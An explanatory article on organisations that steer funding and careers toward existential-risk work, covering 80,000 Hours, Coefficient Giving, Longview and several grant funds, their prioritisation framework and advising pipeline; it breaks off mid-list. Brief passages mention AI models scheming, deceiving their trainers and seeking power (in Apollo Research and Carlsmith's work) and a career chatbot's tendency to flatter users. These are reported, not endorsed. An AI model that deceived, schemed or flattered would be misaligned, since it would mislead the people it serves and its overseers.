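# Organisations that connect existential-risk researchers with funders and career advice

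## What are these organisations, and why did they appear?

A small group of organisations connects people who want to reduce existential risk with the money and jobs they need to do it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. The organisations compare such problems, advise wealthy donors, choose projects for grants and steer people into careers. The best known are 80,000 Hours, a career service; Coefficient Giving, a funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025; Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors; and two funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. As intermediaries, they affect research mostly through the people and projects they choose to help.

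In 2023, for example, Jesse Hoogland and a few colleagues wanted to study how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains, hoping to make AI systems safer. Their research group's first funding came through Manifund, a platform where donors give individuals budgets to make grants at their own discretion, a practice known in the field as regranting. Four regrantors gave the project a total of $143,200, according to *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, a post from Manifund's staff. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland in a training programme and knew his work first-hand.

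The group became Timaeus. Three of the regrantors had published their reasons for giving, and Manifund's staff write in *Why self fund your regranting* that these reasons helped Timaeus when it applied to larger funders. One was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose assessors evaluate applications on behalf of donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In its 2026 round, the fund recommended that Timaeus receive at least $369,000 from Tallinn and $144,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

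Someone has to fill the posts that grants pay for. The best-documented example comes from a different group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Rosie Campbell told the Future of Life Institute, in its profile *Rosie Campbell*, that she came across effective altruism and the arguments for working on AI safety while she was a research engineer at the BBC, using machine learning to automate the coverage of live events. She then became the Berkeley centre's assistant director "as a direct result of advising", as she says on 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*. According to the Foresight Institute's *Rosie Campbell*, she later worked on policy at OpenAI and now manages Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have moral status. Her testimonial appears on a page meant to attract applicants,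 and she had already come across the arguments for AI safety elsewhere, so we can't tell from it what she would have done without the advice.

### The ideas behind them

Existential risk is narrower than global catastrophic risk, a term that funders often use alongside it. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could do severe or even irreversible harm to humans on a global scale, and gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Humanity might recover from such a pandemic, in which case it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Much of the practical work is the same for both kinds of risk. For example, a grant for better detection of new pathogens addresses both.

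Effective altruism is a movement and set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with one's money and time. Its followers compare causes as well as charities. A donor first decides whether to fund work on malaria, factory farming or engineered pandemics, then chooses an organisation.

Longtermism is the view that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important moral priorities. The argument is largely that far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so an event that prevented their lives, or left them permanently worse off, would be an enormous loss. This view helps explain why several of these organisations put existential risk ahead of problems whose victims are easier to count. People who reject longtermism can still want to prevent extinction, because it would kill everyone now living.

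### Three functions

Funders decide which problems to work on before they decide whom to fund. The field calls this cause prioritisation, which means comparing problems to decide which should get extra money and people first. An adviser who does it well can change what a donor cares about. Cari Tuna, who gives with her husband, Moskovitz, through their foundation, Good Ventures, described such a change in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview by Stanford PACS, the university's centre for the study of philanthropy. She said that for most of her time as a donor she had cared most about global health. She came to share her colleagues' urgency about AI by watching the technology advance and by trusting the people closest to it.

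Matching money to projects is the most varied of the functions. A donor adviser recommends grants to wealthy people, who make the final decision. Longview Philanthropy works this way. Its services range from short recommendations to residential summits and the design of a whole giving strategy, and are free to the donor, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's profile *Longview Philanthropy*. A pooled fund combines money from several donors, and professional grantmakers, who find, investigate and recommend grants, decide where it goes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund" because it mainly organises applications and evaluations so that donors can decide where to give.

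Career guidance directs people towards useful work, much as grantmaking directs money towards it. 80,000 Hours, named after the approximate number of hours in a working life, publishes research and a podcast, lists vacancies, offers free one-to-one calls and searches for candidates on behalf of employers. Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports that it had grown to 50 staff, 12 of them in career services. The update also reports that a survey of 91 employers identified about 181 new placements (jobs, fellowships and similar positions) that the staff attributed to the job board. Donors fund the advice because they believe some recipients will do more good than they otherwise would have.

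### Why markets and universities left a gap

Companies have little reason to sell protection against extinction, because most of the people who would benefit cannot pay. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, makes the general case in the essay *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2025). He argues that some beneficiaries have neither market power nor a political voice, and that research spreads its benefits so widely that hardly anyone can charge for them. In AI and biotechnology, he adds, the company that advances fastest collects the reward while other people bear much of the risk. Future generations are an extreme example of his first point, since they have no money and no vote.

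Berger also argues that donors need an intermediary because of how philanthropy works. Donors mostly choose causes from personal passion or experience. Reliable information about exceptional opportunities is scarce, and philanthropy has no common measure of success comparable to profit in business. A foundation can also keep funding poor projects for as long as its endowment lasts, whereas a company that loses money eventually closes.

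Berger adds that three in four of the richest billionaires in the United States have so far donated under 5% of their fortunes, and that donors often say this is because they lack confidence that they can find outstanding opportunities. That explanation deserves some caution, because Berger was looking for new clients when he wrote it, and billionaires who do not much want to give may use it as an excuse. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, but her account carries more weight because she and Moskovitz acted on it with their own money. She told Stanford PACS that when they began there was "no infrastructure for donors like us", and that most people advised them to follow their passions. They had no particular passion to follow, so they hired no staff for Good Ventures and helped to build a separate research team that other donors could eventually use.

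Berkeley housed Campbell's centre, and philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied existential risk, but the field was very small. Open Philanthropy began to fund AI safety in 2015, when, as Tuna recalls, most people thought the risks speculative. Coefficient Giving still describes global catastrophic risk as a subject with relatively few full-time workers and relatively little philanthropic or institutional funding. A university careers office has no obvious reason to specialise in a field with so few jobs. Jessica Almy, policy director of the Good Food Institute, recalls in a testimonial for 80,000 Hours that university counsellors tend to concentrate on job listings, networking and the wording of a résumé, whereas she wanted to think about the next 30 years. Almy is one satisfied client, and she works on food, so her account is weak evidence about universities in general,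 but the two kinds of advice do differ in purpose.

Projects were also hard to judge. A new research group often has no publications, and few people understand its proposal well enough to assess it. An outsider could have looked up Hubinger's reputation in 2023, but only Hubinger knew what Hoogland had been like to supervise. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (covertly pursuing their own goals), was at a similar stage when it started in May 2023 with eight people. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $2 million, and three Manifund regrantors added $335,000 between August and December. Manifund's staff report in *Regranting in 2026* that the group has since tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release and grown to around forty people. They chose both cases to argue for regranting. The cases show that well-placed insiders can recognise a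 promising group early, but not how often they do, or how many good applicants lack a friend among the insiders.

### How the organisations grew

The British branch began in November 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, together with Ord's wife, Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a significant part of their income to cost-effective charities. According to Giving What We Can's *Our history*, 64 people joined within a year and pledged $21 million. Volunteers ran the organisation until 2012. The founders were mainly concerned with global poverty at the time, and existential risk became prominent later.

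In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours to apply to careers the thinking that Giving What We Can applied to donations. The two projects needed a shared legal entity, so the Centre for Effective Altruism was founded that year as their umbrella organisation. Its founders coined the term "effective altruism" while setting it up, according to the centre's *Our history*. The centre later ran conferences, supported local groups and, in 2017, launched Effective Altruism Funds. One of these, the Long-Term Future Fund, specialises in small grants to individuals and new projects. The funds moved to independent leadership in 2020. 80,000 Hours became independent on 1 April 2025, when it moved from Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed it, to two new British entities, each with its own board (80,000 Hours, 2025).

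The American branch began with the fortune of Tuna and Moskovitz, who met GiveWell in 2011 while setting up Good Ventures. GiveWell, which researches the effectiveness of charities, was recommending proven global health programmes to ordinary donors. GiveWell and Good Ventures then created GiveWell Labs to work out what someone with millions or billions should fund if any cause were eligible. By 2013 the team was looking into global catastrophic risks, and in 2014 the project was renamed the Open Philanthropy Project to signal openness to many causes and a commitment to public reasoning (Coefficient Giving, *Our History*). It separated from GiveWell in June 2017, and the two now have their own staff, money and governing bodies (GiveWell, 2017).

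Other intermediaries followed as the number of interested donors grew. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Tallinn had funded. Manifund opened in 2023 and adopted regranting, a method that the FTX Future Fund had pioneered before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

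On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the staff wanted a name that suited a funder and adviser working with many donors; a coefficient is a number that multiplies whatever is beside it. The old name had also caused confusion, with some journalists thinking Open Philanthropy was part of OpenAI and some applicants mistaking it for the Open Society Foundations. Its former programme areas became funds to which outside donors can contribute. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* still describes Good Ventures as the organisation's most significant partner, for which it serves as outsourced foundation staff.

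### The main organisations

Many of these organisations do more than one job. Coefficient Giving ranks causes, makes grants, advises other donors and pays for career programmes. Longview runs its own funds alongside its advisory work. Some also fund others. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* records a grant of $15,162,840 towards Longview's operating costs, and Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, according to the encyclopaedia article *80,000 Hours*.

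Research institutes and AI companies are clients of this system but not part of it. Timaeus and Apollo receive grants, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ people 80,000 Hours has advised. The last column of the table gives the main source of grants for organisations that move money, and the main source of the operating budget for the others.

| Organisation | Main function | Founded | Main source of money |
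|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Career guidance; research on priorities | 2011 | Coefficient Giving |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Conferences, local groups and an online forum | 2011 | Grants, including from Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaking; research on priorities; advice to donors | 2014, as the Open Philanthropy Project | Good Ventures (Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz) |
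| Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants to individuals and new projects | 2017 | Donations from many donors |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advice to major donors; pooled funds | 2018 | The donors it advises; Coefficient Giving helps with running costs |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Evaluation of applications on behalf of donors | 2019 | Jaan Tallinn, with Dustin Moskovitz also contributing in 2026 |
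| Manifund | Regranting and open fundraising | 2023 | Donors who assign budgets to regrantors |

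## How do they decide which problems deserve people and money?

Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours compare problems by importance (how much good a solution would do), tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem already gets). Open Philanthropy created the framework, and 80,000 Hours later developed a numerical version with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*.

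### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A donor wants to know how much good one more dollar will do. That is hard to estimate directly, so the framework splits it into three ratios, which Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, writes out in this form:

| Factor | Ratio | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ % of the problem solved | How much better would the world be without this problem? |
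| Tractability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources | How much of it would a doubling of effort solve? |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar | How much does one dollar add to the present effort? |

Multiplying the ratios cancels the percentages:

importance × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra dollar

A career adviser can put a year of someone's work in place of the dollar.

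Neglectedness counts in a problem's favour because people tend to take the best opportunities first. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, for example, but governments and the Gates Foundation already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor can probably do more elsewhere. Neglect can also be a sign that a problem is hard to solve. Ageing contributes to almost two thirds of the world's ill health, yet very few institutes try to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists think it is too hard.

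### A worked example

Suppose a donor must choose between two invented problems. Crop blight is a fungus that might one day destroy the world's wheat. Ending the threat would save, on average, 100 million years of healthy life each year. The world spends $10 million a year on it, and the donor guesses that doubling this would solve 1% of the problem. River fever is a common disease. Ending it would save 10 million years of healthy life each year. The world spends $100 million a year on it, and doubling that would solve 10% of the problem.

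For crop blight, solving one percentage point of the problem adds 1 million healthy years, a 1% rise in spending solves 0.01 of a percentage point, and one extra dollar raises spending by 0.00001%. Multiplying these gives 0.1 healthy years per dollar, or $10 per healthy year. The same calculation for river fever gives 0.01 healthy years per dollar, or $100 per healthy year, so an extra dollar adds ten times as many healthy years when spent on crop blight.

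The donor could check the spending figures against budgets, but the 1% is a guess about the future. Changing only that guess gives these results:

| Share of crop blight that doubled spending would solve | Cost of a healthy year | Compared with river fever |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 | 100 times better |
| 1% | $10 | 10 times better |
| 0.1% | $100 | Equal |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | 10 times worse |

80,000 Hours says tractability is usually the hardest factor to score. It scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times the effect, so a user can add the three scores instead of multiplying. Crop blight would score 24 and river fever 22. The staff are reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, a factor of 100, so they would consider these two problems close.

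Kwa argues that tractability varies less than people suppose, assuming that each doubling of resources solves a similar share of a problem. If the next doubling has a 10% chance of solving one problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times its present resources, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks few solvable problems are that hard, and few are ten times easier, because a single doubling would solve them. Most should therefore fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. That range is still wide enough to determine whether crop blight wins overwhelmingly or only ties.

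The assumption about doublings can also fail. A commenter on Kwa's post argued that doubling the world's spending on a COVID-19 vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because no one could distribute a vaccine to billions of people for that sum, whereas doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given a real chance of success.

Work on some problems, such as proving a theorem, is valuable only if someone finishes it. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) suggests that open questions in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could be of this kind. Suppose such a problem will get 10,000 researcher-years of work, and a donor could double that. If the donor knew that it needed 15,000, the extra money would determine whether it was solved. But suppose it might need anything from 1,000 to 100,000,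 with each doubling in that range equally likely to be the one that solves it. The chance that the donor's money makes the difference is then log 2 ÷ log 100, about 15%. If the range runs from 100 to a million, the chance falls below 8%. The work may still be worth funding at those odds, but a donor who uses a single best guess of the difficulty will overrate it.

Importance is uncertain in a different way, because it depends on values as well as facts. 80,000 Hours' scoring guide gives reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point the same score as saving a billion years of healthy life each year. The staff describe such exchange rates as extremely uncertain and as their own considered judgement. Someone who cares less about future generations would choose a different rate and could get a different ranking from the same evidence.

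### Who makes the rankings

The founders of 80,000 Hours moved from global poverty to factory farming, which affects far more individuals and receives much less money, and then to future generations, according to its article *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. In 2016, the year a neural network mastered the board game Go, they decided that AI was the most likely cause of the next transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The first two moves depended on a wider view of who matters, extended first to animals and then to people not yet born, and that view cannot come from the formula.

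80,000 Hours has since stopped scoring problems numerically. In a reply to *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, its website director said that the scores looked more precise than they were and had not been driving the staff's opinions. Instead, the director surveyed colleagues and outside advisers about their personal rankings, started from the previous list and made the final decision without a vote. 80,000 Hours does not publish the survey answers. It had two research staff at the time, and the director acknowledged that one person's views would have an outsized influence.

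Choosing advisers is difficult too, because people usually study a problem because they think it matters. The staff therefore filter experts' opinions through their own judgement and also consult generalists. 80,000 Hours' *Research process and principles* acknowledges that most of the outside advisers share the organisation's basic worldview, and that if this worldview were deeply mistaken, "it'd likely be hard for us to find out and course correct". The staff also often draw on research by Coefficient Giving, their biggest funder.

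Open Philanthropy made a more elaborate attempt to show outsiders its assumptions. Around the start of 2019 it set up a worldview investigations team to examine the beliefs behind its choice of causes, especially those about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls a summary of the hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." On "soon", Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate when transformative AI might arrive, and Carlsmith studied how much computing power would match the human brain. Tom Davidson examined how fast AI might improve once it approached human ability, and whether it could cause explosive economic growth. Carlsmith also wrote about why AI systems might seek power and whether they might deceive the people training them.

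The team wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow its argument and either accept it or find the mistake, even if they did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff. It modelled its reports on GiveWell's published analysis of charities that distribute bednets against malaria. The comparison has limits, because GiveWell can use trials of bednets, while nobody can run a trial of the arrival of transformative AI. But a written chain of assumptions is easier to criticise than a director's overall impression. Carlsmith, who eventually led the team, says its members expected few people to read the reports closely but thought it important that anyone could.

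The 2024 Meta Coordination Forum survey asked 25 effective altruism leaders at the forum how to divide resources among causes, how fast to spend them, which skills to recruit for, how much a new employee was worth and how quickly the movement should grow. Most of them worked on community building and similar support for the movement. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran the survey with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours.

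On average, respondents wanted 45% of effective altruism's resources over the next five years to go to longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks, 24% to work that helps animals in the near term, and 23% to work that helps people in the near term. When asked about more specific causes, they gave an average of 27% to AI safety, 16% to global health, 15% to farm animal welfare, 10% to community building and 8% to biosecurity. Individual answers varied widely, from about 5% to 45% for AI safety. Respondents leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than other ideas in effective altruism. Support for doing so had fallen since 2023, though the forum had also invited different people.

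Respondents rated leadership and strategy as the most valuable skill to recruit, at 6.8 out of 7, and philosophical training as the least, at 3.0. The average respondent thought that gaining one person with the potential of a typical junior employee was worth about $2 million to the community, and a senior equivalent about $7 million. At those values, Rethink Priorities notes, a project that brought in one extra junior recruit a year could justify a $2 million annual budget. But answers to the hiring questions typically differed by factors of 100 to 1,000, and many respondents worked for organisations whose purpose is recruitment. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two attendees later wrote that they had felt rushed. The forum had also chosen its guests with branding and fundraising decisions in mind. The survey is a useful record of these people's views, but weak evidence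 about how people and money should be divided.

### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AI

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to devote its new effort to helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a person can, go well. The staff had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, but some programmes had given it much more attention than others. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives the reasons for the change. The staff thought AGI might arrive far sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms around it, so people still had a chance to influence them. Relatively few people were working on the risks, and 80,000 Hours could steer more people into that work.

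The decision affected some programmes more than others. Advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI risk, so their work changed little. The job board kept vacancies in other fields, because listing them takes little time away from finding AI jobs, but raised the standard for including them. Writing about another cause takes time away from AI, so the website team stopped planning articles on unrelated subjects. Older pages stayed online with less promotion. The podcast, which had covered many topics, turned towards AI, and the headhunting service planned to approach more candidates directly. Staff judged projects by how much they would help AI go well, whatever their subject, so biosecurity remained within the new focus where it overlapped with AI.

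80,000 Hours also changed its list of problems, as *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains. The staff added the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power, and placed it near the top despite their uncertainty about how likely or severe it was. They merged nuclear weapons into the entry on war between great powers. They also removed the entries on building effective altruism, improving institutions' decisions and researching global priorities, because these were ways of solving problems and were hard to rank against the problems themselves.

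In its strategy document of May 2026, 80,000 Hours keeps its focus on AI. It says that the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin" are AI systems with goals of their own, extreme concentration of power, and biological risks that AI makes worse. The stated purpose of its podcast is now to produce AI content, and its video team makes long documentary-style films about AI risk. 80,000 Hours describes itself as cause-neutral, meaning that it would change its focus if its staff came to think another problem was more pressing.

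Some supporters of effective altruism regretted the decision. Commenting on 80,000 Hours' announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user named Rocky called the new direction valuable but mourned the loss of a career service for many causes. Rocky argued that the service had taken thirteen years to build its advice, reputation and place in search results, and that smaller organisations could not replace it quickly. Rocky also argued that short AGI timelines make experts on nuclear war and pandemics more urgently needed, including those who doubt that AGI is near. Rocky preferred a separate organisation for AI under a new name, with at least a lean version of the old service continuing under the old one.

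A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one. But it also had to decide how to use its existing staff and website, and the site did not convey the urgency the staff felt. The staff member added that the older articles and the general career guide would remain useful to people who disagreed about AI, and that work on nuclear and biological risks still mattered. They conceded that 80,000 Hours might lose some of its traditional audience, which could even reduce its effect on AI.

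The staff member also saw the decision as less of a break than Rocky did, and some evidence supports that view. A university teacher had already written in the forum discussion about the rankings that they were wary of recommending 80,000 Hours to students who were not longtermists. In an earlier statement about whom it served, 80,000 Hours had excluded people whose best options were outside its priority career paths and nearby alternatives. But it also reported in that statement that it had become the most common way for people to discover effective altruism, so narrowing its focus affects many people who have not yet chosen a cause.

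The leaders surveyed wanted about a quarter of the movement's resources to go to AI, but this does not settle the dispute, because one organisation can specialise while the movement as a whole spreads its effort. 80,000 Hours' framework recommends that a large group divide itself among several problems. Such a division works only if someone else advises people on the problems that a specialised organisation leaves out. The announcement named Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers as alternatives and invited new organisations for biosecurity and nuclear security, but there is no guarantee that anyone will found or fund these new organisations.

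Short timelines were the other main point of dispute. The original announcement called AGI by 2030 plausible. 80,000 Hours changed the wording to "within the next decade" in early 2026, explaining that its staff now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. The May 2026 strategy uses a deliberately cautious date, stating that AI able to do most economically valuable mental work will probably exist by 2040. The staff had called the decision a bet from the start and accepted that other problems might prove more pressing if AI progress stalled.

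If AGI arrived five years later than expected, the case for working on AI would be almost as strong, because the possible harm would be just as great and people would have more time to prevent it. But the case for dropping other problems so quickly would be weaker. 80,000 Hours no longer investigates problems unrelated to AI, and its staff expect their views on those problems to become out of date, which will matter more the longer AGI takes to arrive.

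### How much the rankings can establish

In early 2026, 80,000 Hours' list of problems put two dangers from AI at the top and catastrophic pandemics third. 80,000 Hours also explains how the ranking would change if readers rejected its main premises about AI, existential risk, future generations and uncertain bets. Factory farming and global health would rise, and global health might come first for readers who also gave no moral weight to animals. Someone who cared only about people alive today could still put AI and pandemics at the top if they expected transformative AGI as soon as 2030. The ranking therefore depends less on longtermism, and more on a forecast about technology, than critics might assume.

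Large differences in spending are the most reliable part of the comparison. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends $1–2 billion a year on preventing engineered pandemics, about one five-hundredth of what it spends on climate change. Even if that estimate were wrong by a factor of five, pandemics would still be far more neglected. There is no similar measurement of how much another thousand researchers would reduce the danger from AI. The staff are cautious about the largest ratios their method produces. Their scores once implied that working on some problems was 10,000 times more effective than working on others, which they did not believe. They now say that work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times more valuable than work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries.

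Agreement within the field is weaker evidence for its priorities than the number of people who agree suggests. 80,000 Hours consults advisers who mostly share its outlook, uses research from its largest funder, and helped to design the survey of leaders. Many of these people have read the same reports, so a mistake in one report could mislead them all. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached it independently, or if specialists who reject longtermism had ranked the problems similarly.

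A commenter in the forum discussion about the rankings proposed publishing a separate list for each of several goals. The commenter guessed that farm animal welfare would top a list for improving welfare over the next few decades, biological risks would top one for preventing global catastrophes in the same period, and AI would top one for preventing extinction this century. Readers could then choose their own goal and argue with 80,000 Hours only about the estimates.

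## How does career guidance lead people into existential-risk work?

80,000 Hours uses its list of problems to decide which careers to promote, whom to advise and which vacancies to publish. Its services reach very different numbers of people. Its most popular video has millions of views, its advisers hold a little over a thousand calls a year, and its headhunters have helped place a few dozen people since 2025. An invented example may show how the services fit together. Ruth is a 28-year-old software engineer at a bank in Leeds who has never heard of effective altruism.

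### From a video to the career guide

Ruth might start with a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes human ability. The film launched 80,000 Hours' YouTube channel, AI in Context, in July 2025. 80,000 Hours reported nearly two million views in the first week, and Koehler (2026), a member of its staff, reported more than 10 million by May 2026. Ruth might instead find the organisation's podcast, which released 45 long interviews in 2024, or its website, which had 6.6 million visits that year.

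From any of these she could move on to the career guide, which covers choosing a problem, building skills, judging one's fit for a job and making a plan. After the FTX exchange collapsed, 80,000 Hours revised the guide to say more about avoiding harm. The 2023 edition presents Sam Bankman-Fried, the exchange's founder, as a cautionary tale about earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate). The staff added two chapters on AI for the next edition, planned for May 2026 with Penguin Random House.

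Nobody selects Ruth at this stage, because one more reader or viewer costs almost nothing. But 80,000 Hours does aim to reach English speakers aged roughly 18 to 45 who have unusual ability and are willing to weigh everyone's interests impartially. Its staff believe that a small share of people often have most of the effect in the most important fields.

That belief also affects how they advertise. Between 2023 and mid-2025 they spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. The campaigns reached many people, but in 2025 the staff concluded that they were paying too much for each promising person reached. They planned to cut marketing from about $3 million in 2024 to about $1 million a year.

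### The chatbot and the application

Suppose the guide persuades Ruth, a software engineer at a bank, to work on AI safety, but she can't see where she would fit in. The advice page offers a chatbot she can use immediately and a video call with a human adviser, which she must apply for.

80,000 Hours released a test version of its chatbot, AdvisorBot, in late 2025 to help people prepare for calls and look for jobs. By September 2026 anyone could use it. Addison, Luca and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)* that it runs on Claude Fable, Anthropic's general-purpose language model. The team added instructions about career advice, a search of the job board, a quiz and a memory for earlier conversations. It did not train a model further, because Anthropic does not allow this with Fable and the team thinks Fable handles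 complicated questions better than an open model it could train. It also did not build a system to feed the chatbot 80,000 Hours' articles, because Fable learned much of their content in training. It instructed the chatbot to search for the articles when details or recent changes matter.

Chatbots tend to flatter, so the team tests whether this one avoids empty encouragement when a user rightly suspects that a job is out of reach. Addison still sees some poorly calibrated replies and suggests that users discuss their conclusions with a friend or mentor. If Ruth asked for jobs in animal welfare, the chatbot would look for them, but if she asked which cause to choose, it would probably bring up AI safety.

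Users rated the chatbot 6.0 out of 7 on average across 911 responses. People who had calls with human advisers in 2024 rated their usefulness at 6.03. The two scores are hard to compare because the request to rate the chatbot appears after its fourth message. People who give up sooner never see the request, and those who answer have had no time to try the advice.

Applying for a human adviser takes about ten minutes. The form mainly asks which problems Ruth thinks are most pressing and which careers she is considering. 80,000 Hours looks for people who make social impact one of their main career goals, think about it analytically and already know the basic ideas. They should also want to work on one of its priority problems, especially AI, and be able to excel in a demanding career. Ruth's experience and interest in AI would help. Someone who mainly wanted to work on animal welfare would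 have to meet a higher standard.

Software now handles part of the selection. The staff based its criteria on more than 20,000 applications they had reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 calls. When they are highly confident that the software matches their own judgement, they may let its decision stand without reading the application. Applicants can ask the staff to reconsider a decision. The staff periodically check that the software's decisions still match theirs, but this would not reveal mistakes common to both.

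### The odds of getting a call

Competition for calls with 80,000 Hours has grown. In 2020 it received 909 applications and held 284 calls, or about 31 calls per 100 applications. In 2024 it received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls, or about 14 per 100.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for advice | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
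| Calls per 100 applications | 31 | 38 | 25 | 19 | 14 |
| Vacancies published | 1,820 | 3,212 | 4,317 | 5,210 | 5,498 |
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 14.7 | 16.1 | 24.1 | 34.0 | 36.8 |
| Cost of the whole organisation ($ million) | 3.15 | 3.41 | 6.66 | 9.09 | 10.38 |

The third row shows calls per 100 applications, which differs from the acceptance rate because calls and applicants do not match one to one. Someone who applies in December may have a call in January, and some people apply more than once or have a second call. For 2021 the table gives 38 calls per 100 applications, but 80,000 Hours' *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022) reports that about 50% of applicants got a call that year. The staff have also changed how they track some of these figures. Such mismatches are still unlikely to explain the whole fall since 2021.

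The main limit on career guidance is the number of advisers. 80,000 Hours had four in late 2025, who aimed to hold about 300 calls in the first quarter of 2026. By then the staff had raised the standard for accepting applicants, which reduced the number of calls by about a fifth, and had begun to offer calls to promising people who had not applied. The figure of 50 staff for early 2026 seems to exclude contractors, so it isn't comparable with the staff figures in the table.

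### The call and the introductions

If 80,000 Hours accepts Ruth, she chooses an adviser, sends more information and books a video call. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), an advertisement for new advisers, describes the job as 10 to 12 such conversations a week. The adviser has to work out quickly what Ruth could do better than other people and whether she has a realistic picture of the field. If Ruth planned to spend three years retraining as a researcher, but the adviser learned that she had spent five years protecting payment systems from attack, the adviser might suggest AI security instead and introduce her to someone who works in it.

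Some people find introductions the most useful part of career guidance. Zac Kenton, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, writes in a testimonial that introductions from 80,000 Hours played a big part in securing an internship at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Advisers sometimes stay in touch after a call. 80,000 Hours has also made small grants to people who needed money to change careers, and in May 2026 it was looking for an adviser to work out a clearer strategy for these grants.

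### The job board

Ruth can use the job board whether or not she gets a call. The staff list jobs they think would help with a pressing problem, as well as courses, internships and other posts that would mainly build skills. They published 5,498 vacancies in 2024, three times as many as in 2020. Users clicked on them about 960,000 times, or roughly 175 times per vacancy, though many clicks would not have led to an application.

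Since the change of focus in 2025, the staff have featured AI jobs more prominently. For jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare, they now rely more on other evaluators and may miss openings at little-known organisations. They have also built a user portal that recommends jobs and tracks applications. Wider reach has had a drawback for employers, who told 80,000 Hours in its latest survey that the board was sending them more weak candidates than in 2024.

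### A list sent to an employer

Ruth may also hear from an employer she has never contacted. 80,000 Hours ran a headhunting service from 2018 to January 2021, then paused it because early data suggested that advice achieved more for the money. The staff restarted it in 2023, when they knew more candidates and employers. They also thought powerful AI might arrive soon, which made a service with quick results more attractive.

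Until April 2025, each search took a person two to five hours. After that, a hiring manager filled in a form, a language model produced a list of candidates, and a member of staff checked it in as little as five minutes. The team completed 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, compared with a previous quarterly record of 47. Late that year, the staff turned back towards searches led by people with help from AI, because they had decided that a few excellent lists for the leading organisations were worth more than many good ones. They also expected to use what they learned to improve the automated version.

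80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Associate / Specialist* (2026), a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, gives the current procedure:

1. A hiring manager describes the post, and an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 people to produce a first list.
2. A headhunter reads the manager's comments on that list or talks to the manager for 15 to 30 minutes.
3. The headhunter uses Claude to write and adjust a rubric, a set of criteria for judging how well each person fits the post.
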